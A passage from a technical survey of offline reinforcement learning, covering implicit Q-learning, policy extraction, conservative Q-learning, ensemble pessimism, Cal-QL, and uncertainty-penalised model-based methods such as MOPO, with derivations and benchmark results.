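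Signs of this also appeared on HalfCheetah, where the iterative algorithm's own Q-function overestimated the values of its policies. Q-functions trained from scratch on separate data did not show the same bias, although their squared error grew as the policy moved away from the data.

Repeated backups spread both errors and information about rewards, so they can be worthwhile when the data cover many actions. In experiments that mixed random and medium HalfCheetah data, however, the one-step method needed only a surprisingly small share of medium data to outperform repeated backups.

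### Implicit Q-learning

The one-step method does poorly when good behavior is rare in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) demonstrates this in a small U-shaped maze with one optimal episode and 99 episodes of random actions. A random walker seldom reaches the goal, so the behavior policy's values fall almost to zero a short distance from the goal, and noise determines which action looks best. Finding the route requires backups that assume good choices at later steps.

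Their method, implicit Q-learning or IQL, estimates the value of the best recorded actions without computing a maximum. It uses *expectile regression*, a lopsided form of ordinary regression. The mean of a set of numbers x is the value m that minimizes the average squared error. The expectile at level τ, a number between 0 and 1, minimizes

average of w · (x − m)², where w = τ if x is above m and w = 1 − τ if x is below m

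At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, so the expectile is the mean. A higher τ gives more weight to errors on values above m, so m rises.

Suppose the data for a state contain four equally frequent actions worth 0, 0, 0 and 10. At the minimum, the weighted distances above and below m balance:

τ · (10 − m) = (1 − τ) · 3m

For τ = 0.5 this gives m = 2.5, the mean. For τ = 0.9 it gives 7.5, and for τ = 0.99 it gives 9.7.

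IQL trains a second network, V(s), to predict this expectile in each state. The two networks minimize

loss for V = average of w · ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )²

loss for Q = average of ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

where w is τ when Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise. Both averages cover only recorded transitions. No policy appears in either loss, so a policy that drifts toward unseen actions cannot corrupt the values.

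Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, V(s) rises with τ but never exceeds the value of the best action in the behavior policy's support, and approaches that value as τ approaches 1. Setting τ = 0.5 gives SARSA, and values close to 1 give Q-learning restricted to supported actions. Training is harder when τ is very high, so they used 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze.

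At these levels, the estimate also depends on how common the best action is. If one recorded action in a hundred is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is 0.83. Like distribution constraints, IQL can therefore undervalue a good action because the behavior policy seldom chose it.

IQL is also limited by the data, because in a continuous state space each state usually occurs only once, with a single action. If the network memorized every state, V(s) would equal Q(s, a) and IQL would reduce to SARSA. IQL can improve on the behavior policy's values only because V generalizes across similar states in which the behavior policy took different actions.

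| Average score | One-step method | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 76.1 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 20.9 | 27.3 | 50.6 | 63.0 |

The four methods score nearly the same on the locomotion tasks, where many recorded episodes are already good. The AntMaze data contain few complete routes, so a method has to stitch partial ones together. On the two datasets from the largest maze, the one-step method scored 0 on both, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5.

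### Lucky outcomes

If Kostrikov and colleagues had used a single network and applied the lopsided loss directly to the SARSA target, the network would have overvalued actions that sometimes turn out well by luck. Suppose a drug leads to recovery, worth 100, half the time and to no improvement, worth 0, otherwise. Its true value is 50, but the expectile of these outcomes at τ = 0.9 is 90, so the drug would look better than a treatment that reliably gives 60.

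With two networks, Q's squared-error loss first averages over outcomes, which gives the drug a value of 50. The expectile then compares these averages across actions.

This works only if the data contain enough outcomes to average. It would not help in the earlier example of ten treatments with one record each, where treatments look good only by luck.

Some later variants omit the Q-function, which reintroduces the bias. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes one that scores an action by V(s′) − V(s), the change in value from one state to the next. In a stochastic environment, this score also reflects the effect of chance on the next state.

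### Turning the values into a policy

IQL's value training produces no policy, so a separate step called *policy extraction* has to derive one. Kostrikov and colleagues use *advantage-weighted regression*, or AWR. It is behavior cloning in which each recorded action has the weight

exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β )

The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's *advantage*. These weights come from the exact solution for a KL penalty of strength β. Computing them requires Q-values only for recorded actions. In the example with values 0, 0, 0 and 10, ordinary cloning chooses the best action with probability 0.25, and AWR raises this to 0.71 with β = 5 and to 0.98 with β = 2.

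The extracted policy can still choose unseen actions. Policies are often Gaussian, and a Gaussian can peak between two groups of good actions, as in the earlier dosing example. *IDQL* (2023) makes this criticism of IQL, whose values can favor several separate groups of actions. IDQL instead samples actions from a flexible model of the behavior policy and uses the Q-function to choose among them.

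Other extraction rules, such as TD3+BC's, adjust the policy to increase Q(s, π(s)), which requires value estimates for unseen actions. IQL's training keeps errors in these estimates out of the targets but does not correct them. These errors can make a policy fail even when the values of recorded actions are accurate, as the Atari experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues showed.

IQL policies appear to fail in this way too. Choi and colleagues extracted Gaussian policies from an IQL critic on expert Hopper and HalfCheetah data. Gradient-based extraction failed at a setting where AWR kept its high return, although that setting may not let both rules move equally far from the data. *IQL-TD-MPC* (2023), which adds a planner to IQL, reports that IQL's losses alone do not fully solve the problem once the planner searches over actions. Its planner therefore considers only actions sampled from the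 learned policy.

### Which part limits performance?

These results suggest that AWR is the safer choice, but Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that it often fails to use much of what the value function has learned. They separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy, across eight environments and 15,488 runs. The policy is the bottleneck if giving it more data raises the score but giving the value function more data does not.

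They trained the value functions with IQL, SARSA or a contrastive method for reaching goals. None of these depends on the policy, so the researchers could apply several extraction rules to the same value function:

- **AWR** imitates recorded actions with the weights above.
- **DDPG+BC** maximizes the Q-function directly, with a behavior cloning term that keeps the policy near the data.
- **SfBC** samples several actions from a cloned policy and executes the one with the highest value.

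| Average score over all data sizes | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory walker data, IQL values | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Exploratory walker data, SARSA values | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large AntMaze, IQL values | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large AntMaze, SARSA values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the walker data, replacing AWR with DDPG+BC roughly doubled the score, while replacing IQL with SARSA hardly changed it. The large AntMaze was the exception, because SARSA's values there were too poor for any extraction rule to make up for. DDPG+BC matched or outperformed AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and value function. AWR's results always depended on the amount of policy data.

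Park and colleagues suggest three reasons. AWR's actions stay within the convex hull of the recorded ones, while DDPG+BC can move a little beyond it toward higher-valued actions. AWR also overfits when a few records dominate, since one record with weight e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 records with weight e². Because every weight is positive, a flexible network can also memorize all the recorded actions, good and bad, which amounts to ordinary behavioral cloning.

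The success of DDPG+BC shows that evaluating unseen actions can be worthwhile if the policy stays close to the data and the actions it chooses are never used to compute the value targets. However, the comparison favors methods that need careful tuning, because the researchers ran the policies to choose the best extraction setting for every combination of data sizes. The comparison also covers only continuous actions.

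### Unfamiliar states

Park and colleagues then asked whether policies fail in familiar states or in new ones. They continued training IQL policies online in six tasks and measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, this distance shrank only in the states that the policy visited, and stayed flat in states from the offline dataset even as performance rose. Accuracy in the dataset's states therefore did not limit these policies, although a flat distance does not prove that their actions there were already optimal. The measure is also unreliable when several actions are equally good.

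Datasets from a noisier expert often led to better policies than cleaner datasets because they covered more of the states that a policy might reach by mistake. Another remedy leaves training unchanged but, while the policy runs, shifts each action slightly in the direction that increases its Q-value. This improved IQL on many tasks, even though it relies on value estimates for unseen actions in possibly unfamiliar states.

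### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Broad data alone does not make these methods succeed on long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested IQL and three other methods on four difficult robotics tasks with up to a billion transitions. The datasets had wide coverage, and the researchers removed goals that might require the policy to handle unfamiliar situations. No method solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. The paper's own method, SHARSA, combines SARSA and behavior cloning with shorter decision horizons, and it generally improved most with more data. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

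Other researchers apply the restriction when choosing actions rather than during training. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy purely by cloning, freeze it, and use a critic to select among the actions it proposes. *Value Flows* (2025) uses the same procedure and describes it as an implicit KL constraint. With IQL's critic, the procedure raised the average success rate over 30 tasks from 47.9 to 68.5 percent. With an ordinary Q-learning critic, the rate was about 61.5 percent, so the selection procedure mattered more here than keeping unseen actions out of the critic's training, though that also helped on average.

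The number of actions the cloned policy proposes determines how strongly the critic's errors affect the choice. On a task with two cubes, success rose from 5 percent with one proposal to 77 percent with four, then fell to 62 percent with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the unusual actions that appear in larger samples, which the critic tends to overrate. The method also cannot choose a good action that the cloned policy never proposes.

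The level τ is still hard to choose without trials. Some methods, such as *PIQL* (2025), adapt it during training. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) instead trains critics at several levels and combines them differently in each state. Its main score is the average distance from V(s) of the values below it, divided by the average distance of all values from V(s). For an exact expectile, this equals τ divided by the share of values below V(s). In the example with values 0, 0, 0 and 10, the score at τ = 0.9 is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. The method favors critics with high scores and gives less weight to those whose values do not fit the expectile formula. Combining critics this way improved the resulting policies, but the score depends only on the pattern of a critic's values, so it cannot be used to check whether they are correct.

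Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating OOD overoptimism via in-sample value function in offline reinforcement learning*, as Mao and colleagues did, that avoiding unseen actions altogether sacrifices useful generalization. They keep ordinary Bellman backups for recorded actions and use IQL's expectile value to explicitly limit the estimates for unseen ones.

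## Lowering the estimated value of unseen actions

IQL keeps unseen actions out of its value targets, but its training doesn't control the values the network gives them. Another approach trains the network to give these actions low values, so that a policy can maximize the Q-function without shifting toward them. Researchers call this underestimation *pessimism* or *conservatism*. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, conservative Q-learning (CQL).

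### Pushing values down and up

CQL keeps the usual squared error between the Q-function and its backup target, and adds a penalty. In the simplest version, training minimizes

α · ( average of Q(s, a) over actions from ρ ) + ½ · average of ( Q(s, a) − target )²

The first average uses recorded states and actions drawn from a distribution ρ, which should include actions whose values are likely to be overestimated. The second average uses the recorded transitions. A larger α strengthens the penalty.

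If the Q-function is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

Q(s, a) = target − α · ρ(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where μ is again the behavior policy. The value of an action falls most if ρ chooses it often and the data rarely contain it. But this version also lowers the values of common recorded actions, which makes the estimates lower than necessary. CQL therefore adds a term that pushes the values of recorded actions up:

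α · ( average of Q over ρ − average of Q over recorded actions ) + ½ · average of ( Q(s, a) − target )²

The minimum is now

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( ρ(a | s) / μ(a | s) − 1 )

Values fall for actions that are more common under ρ than in the data, and rise for the others.

Suppose clinicians wait with probability 0.9 in some state and start vasopressin with probability 0.1, while ρ gives each action probability 0.5. With α = 1, the value of waiting rises by 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44, and the value of starting falls by 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4. If the learned policy also gives each action probability 0.5, its expected value falls by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.44 = 1.78. Without the upward push, it would fall by 2.78. The clinicians' own expected value doesn't change, because the rise of 0.9 × 0.44 cancels the fall of 0.1 × 4.

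The 1.78 is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies:

χ²(π ‖ μ) = Σ ( π(a | s) − μ(a | s) )² / μ(a | s) = 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 = 1.78

This is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. When ρ equals the learned policy π, the penalty therefore always lowers the expected value of a policy that differs from the data.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, choosing the policy with the highest CQL value amounts to maximizing the return estimated from the data minus a chi-squared penalty. CQL is thus closely related to behavior regularization, but its penalty grows much faster than a KL penalty as actions become rarer in the data. A policy that always chooses an action with probability 0.1 in the data has a KL divergence of 2.30 and a chi-squared divergence of 9. If the action's probability is 0.001, the divergences are 6.9 and 999. Because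 chi-squared penalties penalize rare actions more strongly, researchers have also tried them in language model fine-tuning.

### Two lower bounds

The two versions of the penalty have different guarantees. Both have to allow for the error from a finite dataset. For a state-action pair with n records, this error is at most

e = C · R / ( (1 − γ) · √n )

in a single backup, with high probability. R is the largest possible size of a reward, and C depends on how variable the rewards and transitions are.

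For the version with only the downward push, the estimate Q̂ satisfies

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a) − α · E( Σ γᵗ · ρ(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ) ) + E( Σ γᵗ · eₜ )

for every recorded state and every action. The sums follow the states and actions that the policy visits from (s, a) onward. If α is large enough, the penalty outweighs the error from limited data, and no action's estimated value is too high.

The version with both pushes has a guarantee only for the policy's expected value V(s), and requires ρ to equal the policy:

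V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · E( Σ γᵗ · χ²(sₜ) ) + E( Σ γᵗ · eₜ )

where n now counts the records of each state. Individual values can still be too high, as the value of waiting was in the example.

Bootstrapping accumulates the penalty just as it accumulates errors. If every state were like the one in the example and γ were 0.99, the policy's estimated value would be 178 below its true value.

With unlimited data, any positive α gives a lower bound in both theorems. With limited data, quadrupling the number of records halves the required α. The second theorem requires a larger α as the policy approaches the behavior policy, because the divergence shrinks toward zero while the error from limited data remains.

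Both theorems assume that the data contain every action that ρ might choose, even though the method is meant to deal with unseen actions. If an action never occurs in a state, the squared error doesn't include it, so in a table, reducing the action's value always reduces the loss, and the value falls without limit. A policy will avoid such an action, which is safe, but the estimated value no longer indicates how good the action is. In a neural network, the weights shared with recorded actions limit the fall, and Kumar and colleagues suggest clamping the values to a fixed range if necessary. They extend the second theorem to neural networks only under simplifying assumptions.

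### The form used in practice

A practical algorithm has to choose ρ. Kumar and colleagues select the distribution that maximizes the average Q-value plus an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. The solution is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and substituting it gives the penalty

α · average over states of ( ln Σ exp( Q(s, a) ) − average of Q over recorded actions )

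The *log-sum-exp* in this formula is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with values of 40 and 30, it is 40.00005. Training therefore mainly lowers the value of the action with the highest current estimate. If that action is also the one in the data, training raises its value too, and the two effects almost cancel.

The expression in brackets is also the behavior cloning loss for a policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so CQL in effect trains one network both to estimate returns and to predict recorded actions. For an action that never occurs, the downward push weakens as its value falls. Once the value is 10 below that of the only recorded action, the push is less than 0.005 percent of its full strength. No finite value minimizes the penalty, but the value practically stops falling.

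With continuous actions, CQL estimates the log-sum-exp from sampled actions, and the estimate becomes noisy when actions have many dimensions. A variant samples actions from the previous policy and weights them by their exponentiated values. CQL adds only about 20 lines of code to a standard actor-critic algorithm and doesn't need a model of the behavior policy.

The right strength α still depends on how much the values of good and bad actions differ. A drop of 4 is large if they differ by 1 but negligible if they differ by 1,000. The original implementation adjusts α automatically in continuous tasks and uses fixed values of α for Atari games.

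### How CQL performed

Kumar and colleagues tested whether CQL's values were lower bounds by comparing the estimated value of each learned policy with its actual discounted return on three Hopper datasets.

| Estimated minus actual value | Medium-expert | Medium-replay | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL with only the downward push | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
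| Lowest of 2 networks | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 networks | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated the returns, and raising the values of recorded actions brought the estimates much closer to the true returns. BEAR restricts only the policy, and on expert Hopper data its Q-function gave the best of several random actions a higher value than the recorded action. This gap grew during training, and the policy eventually deteriorated. With CQL, the recorded actions generally kept the higher values.

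CQL's advantage in the 2020 experiments was largest on mixed data. On datasets that combined random and expert behavior, it scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 91.1 on Walker2d and 110.5 on Hopper, while the best scores from other methods were 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched earlier methods. In the medium and large AntMaze tasks, CQL scored between 14.9 and 61.2, and no other method exceeded 8. The CQL variant that samples from the previous policy scored at most 5.1 on those mazes, although it did better on several robot-hand tasks. On one robot-hand task, where the data came partly from a cloned policy, behavior cloning scored 56.9 and both CQL variants scored about 40.

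CQL's advantage in Atari games depended on the amount of data. The researchers used 1 percent or 10 percent of the transitions from an online DQN agent's training in five games. With 1 percent, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert and 61.1 in Breakout, while the better of two ordinary algorithms scored 384 and 11.0. With 10 percent, CQL's relative lead was smaller, with scores of 13,856 against 8,624 in Q*bert and 269 against 151 in Breakout, and it fell behind in Seaquest and Asterix.

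In later evaluations, including the comparison with IQL described above, CQL performs well but newer methods outperform it. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on 18 locomotion datasets, and it averaged 73.7, compared with 64.2 for BCQ, 52.4 for BEAR, and about 85 for their own two methods. They could not fully reproduce CQL's published robot-hand results, and its performance on those tasks declined after about 200,000 training steps. These later figures all come from papers that propose a competing method, so they may understate CQL's performance somewhat. The lower-bound theorems also do not prevent real networks from diverging, as Yue and colleagues observed with CQL on very small datasets.

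### Taking the lowest of many estimates

CQL lowers an action's value according to how rare the action is in the data. Other methods lower it according to how uncertain the estimate is. An *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, can estimate this uncertainty. The networks fit the same targets for recorded actions, so they tend to agree on those actions, but they may extrapolate differently to others.

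Standard actor-critic algorithms such as SAC often train two critics and use the lower estimate. An and colleagues simply increased the number of critics to N. Apart from SAC's usual entropy bonus, the target in their method, SAC-N, is

target = r + γ · ( lowest of the N estimates of Q(s′, a′) )

The actor also maximizes the lowest estimate. Taking the minimum biases the value downward, the reverse of maximization bias. If the networks' estimates for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest has an expected value of m − cσ, where c is 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500.

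Measurements on medium HalfCheetah data support this explanation. With ten networks, the gap between the average and lowest estimates was much larger for random actions than for actions from the behavior policy. Adding more networks widened this difference.

SAC-N averaged 84.5 on the 18 locomotion datasets, while SAC with two critics averaged 16.2. SAC-N also chose actions further from the data than CQL did. The improvement did not come from the additional networks alone, because CQL with 100 networks did worse on the three medium datasets than CQL with two.

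### Why SAC-N needs so many networks

SAC-N used 10 networks for HalfCheetah and usually 20 for Walker2d, but between 200 and 500 for Hopper. One reason for the large numbers is that c grows very slowly with N, so going from 10 networks to 500 only doubles the penalty.

The networks may also extrapolate in the same direction. In the earlier example of linear extrapolation, the estimate rises from 10 at the edge of the data to 13 at the action 1, which is 0.6 further out. Suppose the networks' slopes have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. The estimates at the action 1 then have a standard deviation of 0.06, and even the lowest of 500 is about 12.8. For the lowest estimate to fall below 10, the slopes would need a standard deviation of about 3.2 with ten networks, or 1.6 with 500. Making the slopes more varied can therefore greatly reduce the number of networks needed.

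An and colleagues express this as a bound. Assume that the networks agree on a recorded action, that they are linear near it, and that their gradients with respect to the action all have length 1. If the cosine similarity between any two gradients is at least 1 − ε, there is a direction in which the variance of the estimates at distance k from the recorded action is at most

k² · ε · (N − 1) / (N · d)

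where d is the number of action dimensions. For a given ε, raising N from 10 to 500 increases this bound by only 11 percent. If the gradients are nearly parallel, the policy can thus move away from the data in some direction with almost no penalty.

Their second method, EDAC, adds a term with weight η that trains the networks to have different gradients at recorded actions. This can leave the values of the recorded actions unchanged while making the slopes around them differ more across networks. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the locomotion datasets, using at most 50 networks for Hopper and 10 for the other two bodies. The table shows its effect on Hopper with 50 networks.

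| Hopper data | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

The extra diversity raised performance from failure to near-expert level on the medium and expert datasets, but lowered it on random data. The best η depends on the dataset, and the researchers chose both N and η by running the policies in the simulator.

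An apparently simpler option is to make the networks' value estimates differ for recorded actions too. In a test on expert Walker2d data, this made the estimates either explode or fall far too low. The best of the three settings had a raw return of 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement reveals errors only if the networks make different ones. The networks in SAC-N share an architecture, a dataset and backup targets, so they can make the same ones. In the earlier example of a drug whose three recorded patients all recovered by luck, every network will overrate the drug, and the lowest estimate will be as wrong as the average. The diversity term in EDAC does not correct this kind of error, because it changes only the slopes.

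SAC-N can also do poorly on small datasets. On a robot-hand task with about 5,000 recorded transitions from human demonstrations, it scored 9.5 with 100 networks, while behavior cloning scored 25.8. EDAC reached 52.1 with 20 networks. EDAC partly solves the problem by training the networks to disagree, but how much they disagree then depends on η as well as on what the data leave uncertain.

Chenreddy and Delage criticize SAC-N for taking the minimum separately for each action. Suppose one network gives two actions the values 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. Choosing each action half the time is worth 5 under either network, but SAC-N uses the minimum of 0 for each action, so it estimates the policy's value at 0. They propose ERSAC, which evaluates the policy under whole sets of action values and takes the lowest result. If the only sets considered are those from the two networks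 and their weighted averages, the estimate is 5. This avoids unnecessary pessimism when the errors for different actions are related.

They also point out that ensembles often fail to separate uncertainty due to a lack of data, which more data would reduce, from randomness in the environment, which it would not. ERSAC still needs diverse estimates, but its basic training loss can reach its minimum when all of them are identical, so developers have to preserve the disagreement in another way, for instance by stopping training early. Ensembles of environment models also rely on disagreement.

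### Values that are too low for later training

Underestimating values does no harm offline as long as the actions are still ranked correctly, but it becomes a problem if the agent later trains online. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that policies trained with CQL often got worse as soon as online training began, and then needed many interactions to recover.

Suppose the policy's preferred action has a true value of 40, but CQL estimates it at 5. The agent explores another action with a true value of 20, and the estimate for that action rises toward 20. This action now appears much better than the preferred one, so the policy switches to it. In a robotic pick-and-place task, the policy's performance recovered just as the Q-values rose to a realistic scale, which fits this explanation.

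Cal-QL prevents the penalty from pushing values too low. A Q-function is *calibrated* with respect to a reference policy if, in every recorded state, its estimate of the learned policy's value is at least the reference policy's true value. Cal-QL uses the behavior policy as its reference. Let B(s) be the behavior policy's value in state s, which the algorithm can estimate from recorded returns without bootstrapping. The simpler form of CQL's penalty then becomes

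α · ( average of max( Q(s, a), B(s) ) over the policy's actions − average of Q over recorded actions )

Once an action's estimate drops below B(s), the downward push stops. If B(s) is 30 in the example, the preferred action's estimate stays near 30 or above, so the action worth 20 does not look better. If the behavior policy is poor and B(s) is only 10, the policy could still switch to the worse action.

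| Average score over 11 tasks | Before online training | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 | 29 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

Cal-QL improved much more during online training and had the best final score in 9 of the 11 tasks, although its offline policies were no better. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 during online training, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Removing CQL's penalty at the start of online training made the average result worse.

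The benefit depends on the data. Nakamoto and colleagues trained both methods on a narrow AntMaze dataset, recorded with a controller that always moved the ant between the same two points. CQL's values were far too low, and its policy never recovered from the initial drop. With a diverse dataset from the same maze, CQL's values were already calibrated and the two methods performed similarly.

De Lara and Shkurti (2026) explain the drop differently in *SMAC*. They argue that the network weights found by offline training are often separated from good online solutions by a region of weights that produce poor policies, which online training then has to cross. They mixed the weights from before and after online training in different proportions and measured how each mixture performed. In two tasks where earlier methods suffered a drop, mixtures of those methods' weights also performed badly. A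 larger dataset did not solve the problem, even when it was sufficient for learning an optimal policy. This evidence is suggestive, but as the researchers acknowledge, real training does not follow a straight line between two sets of weights.

Their method changes the shape of the Q-function as well as its scale. At SAC's optimum, the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is the weight on the entropy bonus. The slope of Q with respect to the action is therefore τ times the slope of the policy's log-probability. SMAC, short for score-matched actor-critic, encourages a similar relationship with the data by adding the penalty

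average of ( slope of Q(s, a) − c(s) · slope of ln μ(a | s) )²

to SAC's critic loss. A diffusion model estimates the slope for recorded actions, with an emphasis on successful episodes, and a small network learns the factor c(s). Half the actions in the penalty come from the current policy and half are uniformly random, so the penalty also covers unseen actions.

Suppose the recorded actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope of their log-probability is 0 at the action 0.2, −30 at 0.5 and −80 at 1. With c = 0.1, SMAC trains the Q-function to have slopes of 0, −3 and −8 at these points. Its values then fall more steeply the farther an action is from the data, whereas an ordinary network could continue an upward trend.

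SMAC's performance did not initially drop in any of the six D4RL tasks when online training continued with either SAC or TD3. With SAC, performance initially dropped for Cal-QL in three of the four tasks where the researchers used it, for IQL in four of six and for TD3+BC in five of six. This test is harder for Cal-QL than its original test, because SAC removes Cal-QL's penalty when online training begins. In four tasks, SMAC's *regret*, the total shortfall from the best observed performance, was 34 to 58 percent lower than that of the best alternative. SMAC ranked second or third in the other two.

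SMAC's offline training takes about twice as long as Cal-QL's and three times as long as IQL's. Part of its success depends on the Muon optimizer, although adding Muon to the other methods did not make them as stable. SMAC's performance deteriorated over time in two tasks when online training used TD3+BC.

### Designs without bootstrapping

The same penalty can help with problems without a sequence of decisions. Suppose engineers have a dataset of robot designs or protein sequences x with measured scores y, and want to find a better design without testing new ones during the search. They can train a network f to predict the score, then adjust a design to increase the prediction. The training targets are measured scores, not estimates, so errors cannot accumulate through bootstrapping. But the search can still find designs whose scores the network overestimates.

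Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) adapted CQL's penalty to this problem in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Their network minimizes

α · ( average of f over designs found by search − average of f over recorded designs ) + ½ · average of ( f(x) − y )²

To find designs for the first average, the algorithm starts from recorded designs and takes 50 gradient ascent steps on the current network's prediction. Training lowers the predictions for the resulting designs because they are the most likely to be overestimated. The final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, so it should stay in the region where the penalty has lowered the predictions. The algorithm adjusts α during training to limit the difference between the two averages.

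With a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs found by the search provably does not exceed their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly, uses a simplified model of neural networks, and adds random noise to the search. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the prediction for a particular design may still exceed its true score.

In tests on seven design problems, each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers recorded the true score of the best one. Conservative objective models had a normalized average score of 0.985. Plain uphill search averaged 0.750 with one network and 0.852 with the mean prediction of an ensemble. Using the ensemble's lowest prediction gave 0.829, no better than using the mean in these tests.

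The penalty helped most with complicated designs. When the task was to design a four-legged robot's body, plain search scored 0.293, while the best recorded design scored 0.565. The conservative model was the only method that improved on the best recorded design in all seven problems. The penalty made no difference in a protein task, where both methods scored 0.864, and in a task with short DNA sequences the conservative model scored slightly lower than plain search (0.945 versus 0.977). Its results also depended less on the number of search steps, which is useful when nobody can measure true scores to decide when to stop searching.

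## Learned environment models with uncertainty penalties

CQL and the ensemble methods correct the Q-function but train it only on recorded transitions. A *model-based* method first uses these transitions to train a model of the environment, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The policy can then act inside this model. If it tries an unseen action, the algorithm at least gets a prediction of the outcome. The model's training targets are real next states, so its errors do not feed back into those targets the way a Q-function's errors do with bootstrapping.

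### Training on imagined trajectories

Most offline versions adapt an online method called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the dataset. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Pick a recorded state, let the current policy choose an action, and draw the next state and reward from one of the networks. Continue from the predicted state, for k steps in total.
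3. Train an actor and a critic on a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trained seven networks and kept the five that best predicted held-out transitions. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, the imagined trajectories were 1 or 5 steps long, and their transitions made up 95 percent of each training batch. The trajectories are short because each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors compound.

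The model will also be wrong in places, and training favors policies whose returns the model overestimates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. Suppose hospital records show blood pressure improving as the dose of a drug rises, but contain only moderate doses. A model may continue the trend, so that a policy giving ten times the usual dose achieves an excellent return in the model but harms real patients. Even a Q-function that perfectly predicts returns in the model could be wrong about the results for real patients.

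In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed signs of extrapolation error when they trained policies in a learned model without any safeguard. The policies performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, their real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates.

### MOPO: subtracting the possible error

MOPO limits exploitation by lowering the reward wherever the model may be wrong. The size of the penalty comes from comparing a policy's true expected return J(π) with its expected return Ĵ(π) in the model, assuming for simplicity that the reward function is known.

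Consider a trajectory that follows the model for the first j steps and the real environment from then on, and let Wⱼ be its expected return. W₀ is the true return J(π), and Wⱼ approaches Ĵ(π) as j grows. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in a single transition, so the gap between them is γʲ⁺¹ times the average, over the pairs that the policy reaches at step j in the model, of

G(s, a) = average of V(s′) under the model − average of V(s′) in the real environment

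where V is the policy's true value function. Adding up the gaps for all j gives

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E( Σ γᵗ · G(sₜ, aₜ) )

where the sum follows the policy through the model.

Nobody knows V, but it cannot be arbitrarily large. If rewards lie between 0 and R, V lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), and G is at most R/(1 − γ) times the *total variation distance* between the model's prediction and the truth. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Now suppose that a function u(s, a) is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. With λ = γR/(1 − γ), the true return satisfies

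J(π) ≥ E( Σ γᵗ · ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · u(sₜ, aₜ) ) )

The right-hand side is the return in the model with the reward r − λu in place of r. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it, and the resulting policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as this penalized return.

The bound also shows how good the policy will be. Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along a policy's path through the model. The policy π̂ with the highest penalized return satisfies

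J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε(π), for every policy π

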